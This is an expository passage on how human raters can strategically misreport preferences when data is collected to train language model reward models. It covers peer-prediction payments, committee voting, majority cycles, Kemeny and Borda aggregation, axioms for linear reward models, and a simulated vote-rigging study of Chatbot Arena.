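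Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium under this scheme, so if the others are honest, any other strategy lowers a rater's expected pay. Honesty also pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, but they can't rule out everyone reversing their reports, which leaves every payment unchanged. They assume that raters care only about expected pay and that disagreement is random variation around a shared order of quality. Real rankings of types of sushi fit these assumptions imperfectly, but honest reports still earned more than misreports. The scheme also needs at least three responses to each prompt, which can increase the number of comparisons up to sixfold.

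Majority rule lets a rater safely report which response she wants to win, whereas the payment scheme rewards her for reporting which one she finds better, regardless of which she wants to win. A partisan may want one response to win even though she finds the other better.

The payment scheme therefore works better when raters provide evidence than when they represent the public. If Ines knows that her tastes are the opposite of most raters', the scheme pays her more for reporting the majority's taste than for reporting her own, so a developer who wants a fair vote would be paying raters like her to misreport their tastes.

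It also fails against raters who coordinate on something other than their own judgments. Suppose everyone in the example agrees to prefer the longer response, and length is unrelated to quality. Their reports then always agree, and the average payment rises from 0.24 to 0.67 units for less work. The theorem doesn't exclude this because it covers only strategies that depend on a rater's private judgment, not on visible features of the responses. A shared preference for one company's style would pay equally well if raters could recognise it.

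### Checks based on a known gap in quality

A developer can also look for careless raters and remove their labels. If it hires the raters, it can mix in questions with known answers or ask the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, explain that neither check works for ordinary chatbot users who are occasionally asked to choose between two answers, because the users write their own prompts and the developer can't make them answer twice.

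Their alternative is to take the two answers from different models, one of which is known to be better on average. If people prefer the better model's answer 70% of the time, an attentive user should choose it in about 35 of 50 comparisons, and a user who picks at random in about 25. More generally, they assume that user $j$ chooses the better model with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right),$$

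where $\mu$ is the better model's true rate of preference and $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-tossing to 1 for full attention. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness, and the developer trains only on labels from users above a threshold. In their experiments, this filtering improved the models trained on the data.

Estimating the size of the gap requires other data. A user who chooses the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a true rate of 60%, or mostly careless with a true rate of 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to distinguish these cases.

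The method is well suited to detecting carelessness, which affects all of a user's labels alike, but it can miss an agenda that affects only a few. Suppose an attentive user deliberately reverses her judgment on one political topic that makes up 5% of her comparisons. Her overall rate of choosing the better model falls from 70% to 68%. Chance alone moves this rate by about six points in a sample of 50, so the filter would keep her labels. The filter could also remove an honest user who likes the weaker model's style, because its model of user behaviour can't represent a careful person with unusual tastes.

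Payments deter a partisan only if she loses more by lying than the lie is worth to her. If one unit in the payment scheme is worth ten cents, Ines loses an average of 4.8 cents per pair by reporting against her own judgment, so an outsider can make lying worthwhile by offering her five cents per pair. The developer can make each unit worth more, but an honest rater in the same example still loses two units on 16% of pairs, so her penalties would grow too.

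## From one pair to many: separable preferences and consistent rankings

A rater who wants to shape a model may label hundreds of pairs and care about the whole set of labels. She could then misreport on one pair to get something she wants more on another. A majority vote on each pair gives her no reason to do this if the label she wants on one pair doesn't depend on the results for the others and every combination of results is possible. Both conditions can fail. For example, when raters compare even three responses to the same prompt, the labels in some combinations contradict each other.

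### A separate vote on every pair

Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, studied voters who choose any subset of a list of objects, such as club members deciding which candidates to admit. The same model describes a dataset if each object is a pair and choosing it means labeling the pair a instead of b.

Twenty pairs allow just over a million sets of labels. If raters could rank these sets in any order, then by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, dictatorships would be the only rules that could produce every set and never reward misreporting. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou therefore assume separable preferences, meaning the label a rater wants on one pair stays the same whatever labels the other pairs receive. She can still care far more about some pairs than others.

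Under this assumption, they prove that the strategy-proof rules that can produce every set of labels are exactly those that hold a separate vote on each pair. Each pair has its own list of winning groups. Response a gets the label if everyone in some winning group prefers it, and a winning group still wins when another rater joins it. They call this voting by committees. If the rule is anonymous, each list reduces to a quota between 1 and the number of raters, so with five raters and 20 pairs there are $5^{20}$ anonymous rules, or about 95 trillion. If the rule must also treat a and b alike on every pair, the only one left is majority voting.

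These rules are strategy-proof because Ines's label on a pair affects only that pair's result. Whatever the results on other pairs, she wants her preferred option to win this one, and a false label can only make that less likely. The harder half of the theorem is that no other rules are strategy-proof. If a rater's label on one pair can change the result on another, someone will sometimes have a reason to lie.

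### Ties, weights and relative thresholds

The 1991 theorem assumes that raters are never indifferent between two sets of labels, which excludes tie labels. *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Voting Rules for Separable Weak Orderings* (Ju, 2001) removes this assumption. Each rater now sorts the objects into goods, bads and nulls, which correspond to the reports a, b and tie.

Ju adds two conditions. First, the rule may use only this three-way sorting, which is automatic when developers collect only pairwise labels. Second, if a rater is indifferent about a pair, changing her other labels must not change the result for that pair. Without the second condition, a rule could let Ines alone decide two pairs and, whenever she reports a tie on one, copy her label from the other. She would never gain by lying, because the copying affects only a pair whose result she doesn't care about.

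Under both conditions, the strategy-proof rules again decide each pair by a separate vote, and more support for a response never hurts it. If the rule is also anonymous, each pair has its own colouring of the triangular grid, and therefore its own extended quota rule. With five raters, there are 64 such rules per pair, and a developer can choose a different one for each pair.

Some reasonable-looking practices fall outside this family. For example, a developer might try to keep prolific raters from having extra influence by dividing the weight of each label for a by the number of labels for a that the rater gave, and doing the same for b. Ju shows that this weighting rewards false reports. If Ines reports a on two pairs, each label has a weight of one half. Suppose that on one pair her label makes the total weights for a and b equal, and that an even split goes to b. If she cares mainly about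 that pair, she can report a tie on the other. Her label on the first pair then has a weight of 1, and a wins there.

A threshold that depends on the rest of the dataset causes a similar problem. In another of Ju's examples, response a replaces the default b only if a leads by at least one vote and by at least its average lead over all pairs.

| Pair | Ines | Jonas | Kofi | Lead of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
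| 1 | a | a | a | 3 |
| 2 | a | b | a | 1 |
| 3 | tie | a | b | 0 |

The average lead is 4/3, so a wins only pair 1. If Ines reports b on pair 3, the average falls to 1 and a wins pair 2 as well. She loses nothing by lying, since she is indifferent about pair 3. A developer who keeps only the half of the pairs with the largest majorities creates the same incentive, because a rater can get one pair kept by making another look more divided. A fixed threshold for each pair avoids the problem.

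### Trading votes across pairs

On a single pair, no group of raters can misreport in a way that benefits every member, as long as they care only about the label. This protection disappears when raters vote on two or more pairs, even if their preferences are separable. Suppose three raters want these labels:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | b | a | a |
| Jonas | a | b | a |
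| Kofi | a | a | b |
| Majority | a | a | a |

Each rater values the pair where they want b at three points and the other two pairs at one point each. Honest voting gives everyone two points. If Ines and Jonas agree to report b on both pair 1 and pair 2, b wins both, and each of them gets four points while Kofi gets none. If all three raters report b everywhere, each gets three points, so together they can reach a result that is better for every rater than honest voting.

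Ju proves that when there are at least three objects, like majority voting, every other rule in this family except dictatorships can produce a result that everyone would like to replace with the same alternative.

These deals are fragile, though. Once Jonas has voted for b on pair 1, Ines does better by breaking her promise and reporting a on pair 2, which gives her all five points. Each rater's honest report is the best reply to anything the others do, so a trade needs some way to check for broken promises or punish them, and raters who can't see each other's labels have neither.

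### When the label on one pair depends on another

Separability fails when a rater's preference on one prompt depends on the result for another. Suppose one prompt asks for a joke about the governing party and another for a joke about the opposition. For each prompt, raters compare a joke with a polite refusal. Ines would like the model to write both jokes, but she cares more about even-handedness than humour. From best to worst, she ranks the results as two jokes, two refusals, a joke about the governing party only, and a joke about the opposition only.

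The other four raters split two to two on the joke about the governing party, and all four prefer to refuse the joke about the opposition. Ines can therefore decide only the prompt about the governing party:

| Ines's report on the governing-party joke | Result | Her rank for it |
|---|---|---|
| joke, as in her favourite combination | (1,0) | third |
| refusal | (0,0) | second |

She does better by choosing the refusal. It isn't clear what an honest label would be, since she prefers the joke if the opposition gets one too and the refusal if it doesn't. She can't express that preference on a screen that shows one pair at a time.

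To benefit from this, Ines has to predict the other result, which a rater never has to do in a majority vote on a single pair. If she values the four combinations at 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, she does better by reporting a refusal when she thinks the model has less than a 25% chance of learning to joke about the opposition. Above 25%, she should report her favourite combination.

A developer can't avoid the problem by changing the quotas either. Suppose raters may want any combination of labels, and the rule gives no rater a veto and leaves none powerless. Majority voting among three or more raters is one such rule. Ju proves that under any of these rules, a rater whose preference isn't separable can sometimes gain by lying. In the proof, Ju arranges the other raters' reports much as in the example, so that this rater decides one pair while the rest are already settled.

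One remedy is to combine the two prompts into a single comparison between "both jokes" and "neither joke". With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof again. But this rules out treating the parties differently, which some raters may want.

### When labels contradict each other

Voting on each pair separately can also produce inconsistent results. Suppose Ines ranks three responses b, c, a, Jonas ranks them a, b, c, and Kofi ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three raters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. These majority labels form a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox. A reward model can't satisfy all three labels, because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a.

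If a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to these three labels alone, all three responses get the same score, even though every rater had a clear ranking. This happens because the three score gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, and the loss is smallest when each gap is zero.

A rater can exploit this. Suppose Ines's true ranking of the responses is b, a, c. If everyone is honest, the majority labels put a first, b second and c last. If she reports b, c, a instead, she creates the cycle above, and b rises from below a to level with it. She helps b by misreporting only her preference between a and c, where her vote is decisive.

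If three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three items at random, their majority labels form a cycle in one case in 18. With five raters, the share is about 7%. Cycles are rarer when raters largely agree, and can be more common when different people judge each pair. If the majority on each of the three pairs is effectively a separate coin toss, a quarter of the results are cycles.

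The share of label combinations that some ranking can satisfy falls quickly as the number of responses grows:

| Responses to one prompt | Pairs | Combinations of labels | Combinations without a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 9 | 36 | about 69 billion | 362,880 |

Suppose the developer requires a result without cycles. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, describe the strategy-proof rules that remain when only some combinations are possible. They divide the objects, here the pairs, into the smallest blocks for which the result in one block never restricts the result in another. The three pairs from a prompt with three responses form one block with six possible results.

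The first case is additive preferences, under which a rater gives each label a value and adds the values up. A strategy-proof rule must then let one rater alone decide any block with more than two possible results, though different raters could still decide different prompts.

Additive preferences are always separable, but some separable preferences aren't additive. For example, a rater with separable preferences may prefer winning pair 1 to winning pair 2 if she loses pair 3, but prefer the opposite if she wins pair 3. The result is more restrictive if raters may hold any separable preference, because a single prompt with three responses, among a thousand prompts with one pair each, would force the developer to let one rater decide the entire dataset.

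These theorems allow for raters with unusual preferences, such as one who cares a hundred times more about one pair than another, or one who wants a combination of labels that forms a cycle. A developer might hope for better rules if raters only want the final ranking to resemble their own.

### Merging whole rankings

Lederer (2026) tests that hope in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, measuring resemblance by Kemeny distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The ranking a, b, c is at distance 1 from b, a, c and distance 2 from c, a, b. A rule for merging rankings is strategy-proof in this sense if no rater can ever bring the merged ranking closer to her true one by reporting a false one.

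The natural candidate is the Kemeny rule, which returns the ranking with the smallest total distance from the raters' rankings. This is the ranking implied by the majority labels if they contain no cycle, and otherwise the one that overrules as few individual judgments as possible. Earlier work that Lederer cites shows that the Kemeny rule is strategy-proof for up to three options with suitable tie-breaking. It is also anonymous and unanimous, meaning, in the latter case, that it puts one option above another whenever every rater does.

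With four options, a voter can gain under the Kemeny rule by misreporting her ranking. In Lederer's example, five voters hold the rankings abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. Majorities of three to two put d above a, a above c, and c above d. The Kemeny rule returns dabc, which contradicts only the majority for c over d. This result agrees with the bcda voter on two of the six pairs. If she reports cbda instead, three rankings tie as the closest to the reports, and a tie-break that favours c selects cdab. That ranking agrees with her true one on three pairs, since she loses b over c but gains c over a and c over d.

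Under the Kemeny rule, a voter who gains on some pairs by lying always loses on others, no matter how many options there are.

Lederer then proves that no rule with certain basic properties is strategy-proof. The exact numbers of options and voters matter:

| What else the rule must do | Where no strategy-proof rule exists |
|---|---|
| return the ranking that the majority labels imply, if they imply one | four or more options, with nine or more voters except 10, 12, 14 or 16 |
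| the same, checked by computer | four options, with three or more voters |
| be anonymous and unanimous | four options, if the number of voters is a multiple of four |
| be anonymous and unanimous | five or more options, if the number of voters is even |
| be anonymous and follow any majority that includes all voters but one | five or more options, with an odd number of voters from three up |

For four options and three or five voters, some rules are anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof. But the computer result applies to them too, so they must sometimes output a ranking that differs from the majority's, even when the majority's ranking contains no cycle. A developer with five raters and four responses who wants a strategy-proof rule therefore has to give up majority voting.

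The proof for nine voters uses a majority cycle that depends on one vote. Any of four voters could break the cycle by swapping a and b, which would make adcb the majority's ranking. Since the rule must not let any of them gain by doing so, its result must be at least as close to each of their rankings as adcb is. These limits, and one more of the same kind, leave adcb as the only possible result. One of the nine voters has the true ranking dbac. If she reports dbca instead, a similar argument shows that the result must be dcba. That disagrees with her true ranking on two pairs, whereas adcb disagrees on three, so she gains by lying.

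The theorem about anonymous and unanimous rules came from a computer search. For five options and two voters, there are 14,400 possible pairs of rankings, and a rule must assign one of 120 rankings to each pair. Lederer encoded the conditions as a logical formula with 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses. A SAT solver, a program for such formulas, showed in under a minute that no assignment satisfies every clause. It did the same for four options and four voters.

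Two arguments extend these cases to more options and more voters. The result still holds if we add options at the bottom of everyone's ranking, because a unanimous rule must leave them there. It also holds if we replace each voter with the same number of identical copies, because if the whole group of copies could gain by lying, one of them could gain by lying alone. This is why the theorem covers even numbers of voters and multiples of four.

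A readable version of the proof for five options and two voters takes more than 20 pages and uses strategy-proofness over 3,000 times. Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, has confirmed the whole theorem.

The possible gains from lying are also large. Lederer counts the pairs on which the result agrees with a voter, and compares the counts before and after she lies. With nine options, a lie can multiply this number at least 27-fold under the Kemeny rule. A rule that orders options by the worst place any voter gives them limits the increase to sevenfold. Rules that award points for each place in a ranking, including the Borda count, have no limit even with three options, because a voter who initially agrees with the result on no pairs can sometimes gain by lying.

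### How far these results depend on their assumptions

Lederer assumes that raters rank all the options without ties. The impossibility result carries over to raters who may report ties, as long as the rule still returns a ranking without ties, because a rule that worked for these raters would also have to work when none of them reports a tie. The positive result for three options doesn't automatically carry over.

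When a rule selects a set of best options, strategy-proofness is harder to achieve if voters can be indifferent. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, use a weak form of strategy-proofness, in which a voter gains from misreporting only if she likes everything in the new set at least as much as everything in the old one, and likes something in it strictly more. Several attractive rules are strategy-proof in this sense when rankings are strict, but not when voters can be indifferent. In that case, every strategy-proof rule that can select each option alone sometimes selects an option that loses to every other option by majority vote.

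Kemeny distance also treats every pair as equally important, which is doubtful for language models. Training pushes a policy towards the response with the highest score, so a rater may care mostly about which response comes first. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies even to three responses. Ines, whose true ranking is b, a, c, can turn the result a, b, c into a cycle. If the tie-break then picks b, c, a, the result still differs from her ranking on one pair, so she has gained nothing by Kemeny distance. But she may still prefer this result, because b is now first. Lederer leaves open whether good strategy-proof rules exist under some other weighting of places in the ranking.

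The framework in Dietrich and List's *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007) covers any set of logically connected statements, such as "a is better than b". They call a rule manipulable if someone who disagrees with the group's verdict on a statement can reverse it by reporting false judgments, even if this also changes the verdicts on other statements. This definition describes an opportunity to manipulate and makes no assumption about which pairs matter most. Whether someone has an incentive to use that opportunity depends on what she cares about.

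Ruling out every such opportunity is a much stronger requirement than Lederer's. If Ines ranks three responses a, b, c, the result b, a, c is closer to her ranking than c, a, b is, but only c, a, b puts a above b. If that is the pair she cares about, she would lie to replace the closer ranking with the more distant one. Lederer's requirement allows this, but Dietrich and List's condition forbids it. The Kemeny rule for three responses therefore meets Lederer's requirement but not Dietrich and List's.

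They prove that a rule cannot be manipulated exactly when it decides each statement using only the judgments on that statement and extra support for a statement never counts against it. Such a rule is again a separate vote on each question. If the group's verdicts must also be complete and consistent, and the group must be able to accept or reject each statement, then only dictatorships meet all these conditions for rankings of three or more options. Their result allows for ties.

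The same conflict arises without rankings. Dietrich and List describe a committee that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, another only at teaching, and the third only at research. A majority thinks the teaching is good and a majority thinks the research is good, but a majority opposes tenure. If the committee votes only on teaching and research and grants tenure when both pass, the candidate gets tenure. But the member who admires only the research can prevent this by falsely calling it poor. If the committee votes only on tenure, nobody can gain by lying, but the committee reaches no judgment on teaching or research. A rubric that passes a response only if it is both accurate and safe has the same structure.

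### Avoiding cycles in a dataset

If every prompt has only one pair of responses, and no response appears in two pairs, the labels can't form a cycle. Whatever the labels are, some scoring of the responses fits them all, so separate majority votes don't conflict at this stage. With several responses per prompt, as in Ouyang and colleagues' rankings of four to nine, a single rater's ranking still contains no cycles, but a developer can create them by merging different raters' judgments pair by pair.

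A developer can keep voting on each pair separately and prevent cycles by dropping pairs without a large enough majority. Dietrich and List give the exact threshold, which is simple to explain for rankings. A rater with a consistent ranking can support at most $k-1$ of the $k$ labels in a cycle. So with $n$ raters, at least one of those labels has at most $n - n/k$ supporters. If every label needs more supporters than that, a cycle of $k$ responses is impossible.

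With five raters, this requires four matching votes to label a pair when the prompt has three or four responses, and all five when it has five or more. If each rater votes independently and is equally likely to pick either response, requiring four votes drops 62.5% of pairs, and requiring all five drops about 94%. A rater still gains nothing by lying if her preferences are separable across pairs and, for each pair, she ranks having no label between the two possible labels.

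Majority labels are also consistent if raters differ along a single dimension. Suppose a developer can line up an odd number of raters from those who like short answers to those who like long ones, so that for every pair, the supporters of one response all stand to one side of the supporters of the other. The middle rater then belongs to every majority, so the majority labels match her ranking. Dietrich and List mention the hypothesis that discussion can bring a group closer to a shared dimension. A rater could still create a cycle by reporting a ranking that doesn't fit this ordering.

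A developer can also avoid cycles by drawing one rater at random for each prompt and using her whole ranking. Every rater then has the same influence, and a rater who wants the result to match her own ranking has no reason to lie about it. As with a single pair, the drawback is that a minority's ranking is chosen with probability equal to the minority's share of the raters. If the developer instead draws a new rater for each pair, the labels can form cycles.

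Finally, raters can compare fewer pairs. If they compare each of eight responses only with a ninth, they judge eight pairs instead of 36, and no combination of labels forms a cycle. But this doesn't guarantee separable preferences. Suppose raters compare b and c only with a, and Ines ranks the responses c, b, a but cares most that c should beat b. If she expects c to lose to a, then a label for b over a would imply that b is better than c. She may therefore report a over b, although she prefers b, to keep the reward model from ranking b above c.

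## How pooled training lets a vote on one pair move another

When a developer merges labels by majority vote on each pair, a rater's label can change only the merged label for that pair. Under pooled training, a rater's label on *a* and *b* also affects how *a* ranks against *c*, so raters can sometimes gain by lying.

### Why pooled training gives a Borda ranking

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $c$, with a tie counting as half a vote for each. The Borda count of $a$ is the sum of $p(a,c)$ over every other response $c$, or a fixed multiple of that sum.

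The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often and the same mix of raters judges every pair. It also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, regardless of the other responses' scores, and that ties count as half-votes. If the developer drops ties instead, pairs with many ties have fewer labels and therefore less influence on the scores.

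The proof rests on one equation. At the scores that fit the labels best, the derivative of the loss is zero, which gives for every response a

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) \;=\; \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side adds up how often the model expects a to beat every other response, and the right side adds up how often a actually did. The model may get individual pairs wrong, but each response's expected total must match its actual total.

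Suppose a has a higher score than b. The model then predicts that a beats any third response more often than b does, and that a beats b more than half the time. This gives a the higher predicted total and, since predicted and actual totals are equal, the higher Borda count. By the same reasoning, equal scores imply equal Borda counts, so ranking by score always agrees with ranking by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise no finite best fit exists when, for example, one response wins every comparison. The penalty adds a term to the predicted side of the equality, and this term also rises with a's score, so the argument still holds.

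Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model on synthetic data to check the result. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every judge valued an option at the number itself. At 0.8 and above, half the judges valued it at twice the number and half valued it at zero. The average value keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda count drops at that point from about 0.9 to 0.45, on a scale where 1 means beating every other option. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

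### Five raters and three colours

Suppose an assistant suggests painting a front door red, green or blue, and five raters compare the suggestions. Two raters rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so blue wins under majority voting.

Pooled training ranks red first. Red gets five votes against green and two against blue, for a Borda count of 7. Blue gets three votes against each of the others, for a count of 6, and green's count is 2.

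Now suppose some of blue's three supporters falsely report that green is better than red:

| | All honest | One supporter of blue lies | Two lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Blue | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first lie brings blue level with red, and the second puts blue ahead, though neither changes a label that involves blue. The lies only reduce red's margin over green, which red needed to stay ahead of blue.

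Three responses give three comparisons but only two independent score gaps, so the fitted model can't match all three vote shares.

| Comparison | Honest votes | Model's prediction | Votes after two lies | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 5 of 5 | 82% | 3 of 5 | 57% |
| Red over blue | 2 of 5 | 58% | 2 of 5 | 43% |
| Blue over green | 3 of 5 | 78% | 3 of 5 | 63% |

With honest labels, the model scores red 0.31 above blue and predicts that 58% of raters prefer red, although only 40% do. After the two lies, it scores blue 0.27 above red. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, training on the honest labels multiplies the policy's odds of suggesting red rather than blue by about 21, while training after the lies multiplies the odds of suggesting blue rather than red by about 15.

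Taking the majority label for each pair removes this gain. Red beats green five to zero if everyone is honest and three to two if two raters lie, so the majority label doesn't change. If all three of blue's supporters lie, that label flips, but blue still beats both red and green, as it did when everyone was honest.

Lying under pooled training also carries a risk that doesn't exist in a majority vote on a single pair. Suppose the other two raters really rank the colours green, red, blue. If everyone is honest, blue wins with 6 points to red's 5 and green's 4. But if all three of blue's supporters put green above red, green wins with 7, the result they like least. A rater therefore has to know roughly how the others will vote to lie successfully. Siththaranjan and colleagues take the incentive to misreport from voting theory, where it is a well-known weakness of the Borda count, not from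 observing raters.

Pooled training can produce a surprising winner even when every rater is honest. If the assistant had never suggested green, blue would have won by three to two. The result also depends on how often each pair is compared. If the developer collects labels on red against green less than a third as often as on each of the other pairs, blue comes first with the same five raters.

### What merging first changes

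The same theorem applies when a developer trains an unrestricted reward model on majority labels. Each response's Borda count is then the number of other responses it beats by majority, plus half a point for each even split. This is its score under the Copeland rule, another standard voting rule. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, credit a 2025 paper by Xiao and others with the corresponding result for reward-model training.

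The Copeland rule reproduces the majority's ranking whenever the majority labels contain no cycle. A rater can still gain by creating a cycle, as Ines did when she brought b level with a, but only if the rater has the deciding vote on some pair. Under pooled training, by contrast, every label moves the scores at least slightly.

The protection also requires several reports per pair. Much of the data that developers collect has only one report per pair. That report is already the majority label, so merging changes nothing and the training is still pooled.

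It's debatable whether blue should win the colour vote. Two of the five raters rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so a developer who wants an answer most people can accept might prefer the Borda result. But the Borda count can also miss the response that raters value most. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value a at 10 and the rest at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values c at 2. Option a has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Yet b has the highest Borda count, because it gets 90% of the votes against c, while a gets only 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, since a comparison doesn't record how much someone cares.

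A developer can postpone choosing a rule by training a model to predict each pair's vote share and then calculating a ranking from those shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the shares are enough to apply either the Borda or the Copeland rule. Among rules that award points for each place in a rater's ranking, only the Borda count, or a rescaled version of it, can be calculated from the shares alone.

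### When responses share parameters

The Borda theorem assumes that each score can be set independently. Under that assumption, if each prompt had its own two responses, a label on one prompt could not affect the scores for another. Real reward models calculate all scores from shared parameters, which is how they can score responses that no rater has seen. The shared parameters give a label on one pair a second way to affect the scores of another, even when the pairs have no response in common.

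*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which a list of numbers, called features, describes each response. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of those features, with the same weights for every response. Each rater's preferences also follow a weighted sum, but the weights differ between raters.

Ge and colleagues test such models against two requirements. The first, unanimity for strict preferences, is that the reward model should score a higher than b if every rater prefers a. The second, which they call pairwise majority consistency, is that if the majority labels imply a ranking that some choice of weights can produce, the reward model should produce that ranking.

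Pooled training can fail both. Suppose the two features are detail and warmth. Four raters give a point of detail a weight of 1 and a point of warmth a weight of 3. A fifth rater dislikes both and gives them weights of −3 and −1. They compare three pairs from different prompts:

| Pair | First response's extra detail | First response's extra warmth | Raters who prefer the first response | Fitted score gap |
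|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | 0 | 4 of 5 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0 | +20 | 4 of 5 | 1.55 |
| 3 | −2 | +1 | 5 of 5 | −0.03 |

On pair 3, all five raters prefer the first response, four because it is warmer and one because it is less detailed. But the fitted model scores it slightly lower than the second. To score the first response higher, the model would have to give a point of warmth more than twice the weight of a point of detail. The labels on the other two pairs lead to a ratio of only about 1.4.

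Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute such failures to limits on the model's weights. Disagreement between raters keeps the weights from growing, because a large weight in either direction contradicts some raters. Pairs whose responses differ greatly, or in a common way, then have the most influence over how the model uses its limited weights. A small difference that everyone likes may have too little influence to count.

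Ge and colleagues prove that both requirements fail for the Bradley–Terry loss and for every other strictly convex loss. They also fail for every convex loss that never falls as the score gap between two wrongly ordered responses widens. The only exceptions are losses for which giving all responses the same score is optimal. The theorem therefore covers the exponential and hinge losses, two common alternatives to Bradley–Terry. Nasipuri and colleagues point out an incorrect parameter value in the proof but say that correcting it establishes the result.

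### Majority labels in a linear model

In the example with detail and warmth, merging the labels by majority before training solves the problem. The three majority labels all favour the first response, and a model that gives warmth more than twice the weight of detail agrees with them. Training on the majority labels finds such weights because no others can bring the loss close to zero. Ge and colleagues prove that training a linear model on majority labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency for almost any nondecreasing loss function.

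Majority voting doesn't guarantee that the trained model will follow a preference all the raters share. A majority label is the same whether the vote was five to nothing or three to two, so when the model can't fit every label, training can't give priority to the unanimous ones.

Suppose there are three features: detail, warmth and humour. The first response has one more point of detail than the second on pair 1, one more point of warmth on pair 2, and one more point of humour on pair 3. On pair 4, it has one point less of each. Ines gives detail, warmth and humour weights of 1, −3 and 1, Jonas gives them 1, 1 and −3, and Kofi gives them 1, 1 and 1.

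| Pair | Ines prefers | Jonas prefers | Kofi prefers | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | first | first | first |
| 2 | second | first | first | first |
| 3 | first | second | first | first |
| 4 | first | first | second | first |

No weights satisfy all four majority labels. The first three labels require a positive weight on every feature, but with those weights the first response on pair 4 scores lower than the second, which contradicts the fourth label. Bradley–Terry training on these labels sets every weight to zero, so all the responses score the same, including the two on pair 1, where the raters were unanimous.

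Changing the loss or the tie-break doesn't help, because a different group of three raters could produce the same four majority labels while being unanimous on pair 2, 3 or 4 instead. Whichever label a rule fails to satisfy, some such group agrees on that label unanimously. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that no rule for linear models can guarantee that it follows unanimous preferences if it uses only majority labels.

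Pooled training on the same reports matches the unanimous vote on pair 1, putting the first response ahead by 1.07. But on each of the other three pairs, it puts the second response ahead by 0.36, against the majority. Neither method is better in all cases.

Merging also lets a lie about one pair affect the others. Jonas has a deciding vote on pair 2. If he falsely reports preferring the second response, the four majority labels become consistent, because Ines's weights satisfy them all. The reward model then scores the first response higher on pairs 1, 3 and 4. Jonas loses on pairs 2 and 3 but wins on pair 4, where honest reports left the responses tied. If users ask the fourth prompt far more often than the others, the lie may well benefit him.

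Ge and colleagues propose a method that satisfies both of their requirements. It fills the ranking from the top down, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those a linear model could put there without violating a unanimous preference. The method needs only the majority on each pair and a list of unanimous pairs. A response in first place stays there if a rater moves it up in their own ranking, but this is a weaker property than strategy-proofness.

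### Larger models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that these failures can occur even when the reward model can represent more than a weighted sum of a few features, as language models can. Unanimity can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Two features and three raters are enough for a counterexample.

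The counterexamples need more responses as the model grows. A polynomial of degree $d$ requires $d(d+1)+2$ responses in carefully chosen positions, or 112 for degree 10. The theorem shows that no fixed capacity is always safe, but not how often a large reward model contradicts a unanimous panel.

Hollender and Kraiczy also find a remedy in the choice of comparisons. Under suitable assumptions, a linear model trained on pooled labels respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Even then, the model can contradict a consistent set of majority labels. They intend the result mainly for systems in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because unanimity becomes unlikely with many human raters. The failure to follow majorities therefore matters more for a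 large panel.

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given. They allow a correction to each response's linear score, and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the unanimous and majority labels. These corrections don't help with new responses, so the researchers also choose the linear part to make few errors on its own. On a real dataset with separate labels from each rater, their linear model violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than one trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry method.

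### Evidence from leaderboards

Language model leaderboards offer a larger test of how a vote on one pair affects other pairs. Chatbot Arena fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to its visitors' pooled votes. Each model on the leaderboard corresponds to a response in the Borda theorem.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated manipulation on about 1.7 million recorded votes covering 129 models. They added 20,000 votes, little more than 1% of the total, to promote one model at a time. The promoted model rose by about four places on average when the attacker voted strategically only in comparisons that included it, and by about ten when the attacker voted strategically in every comparison.

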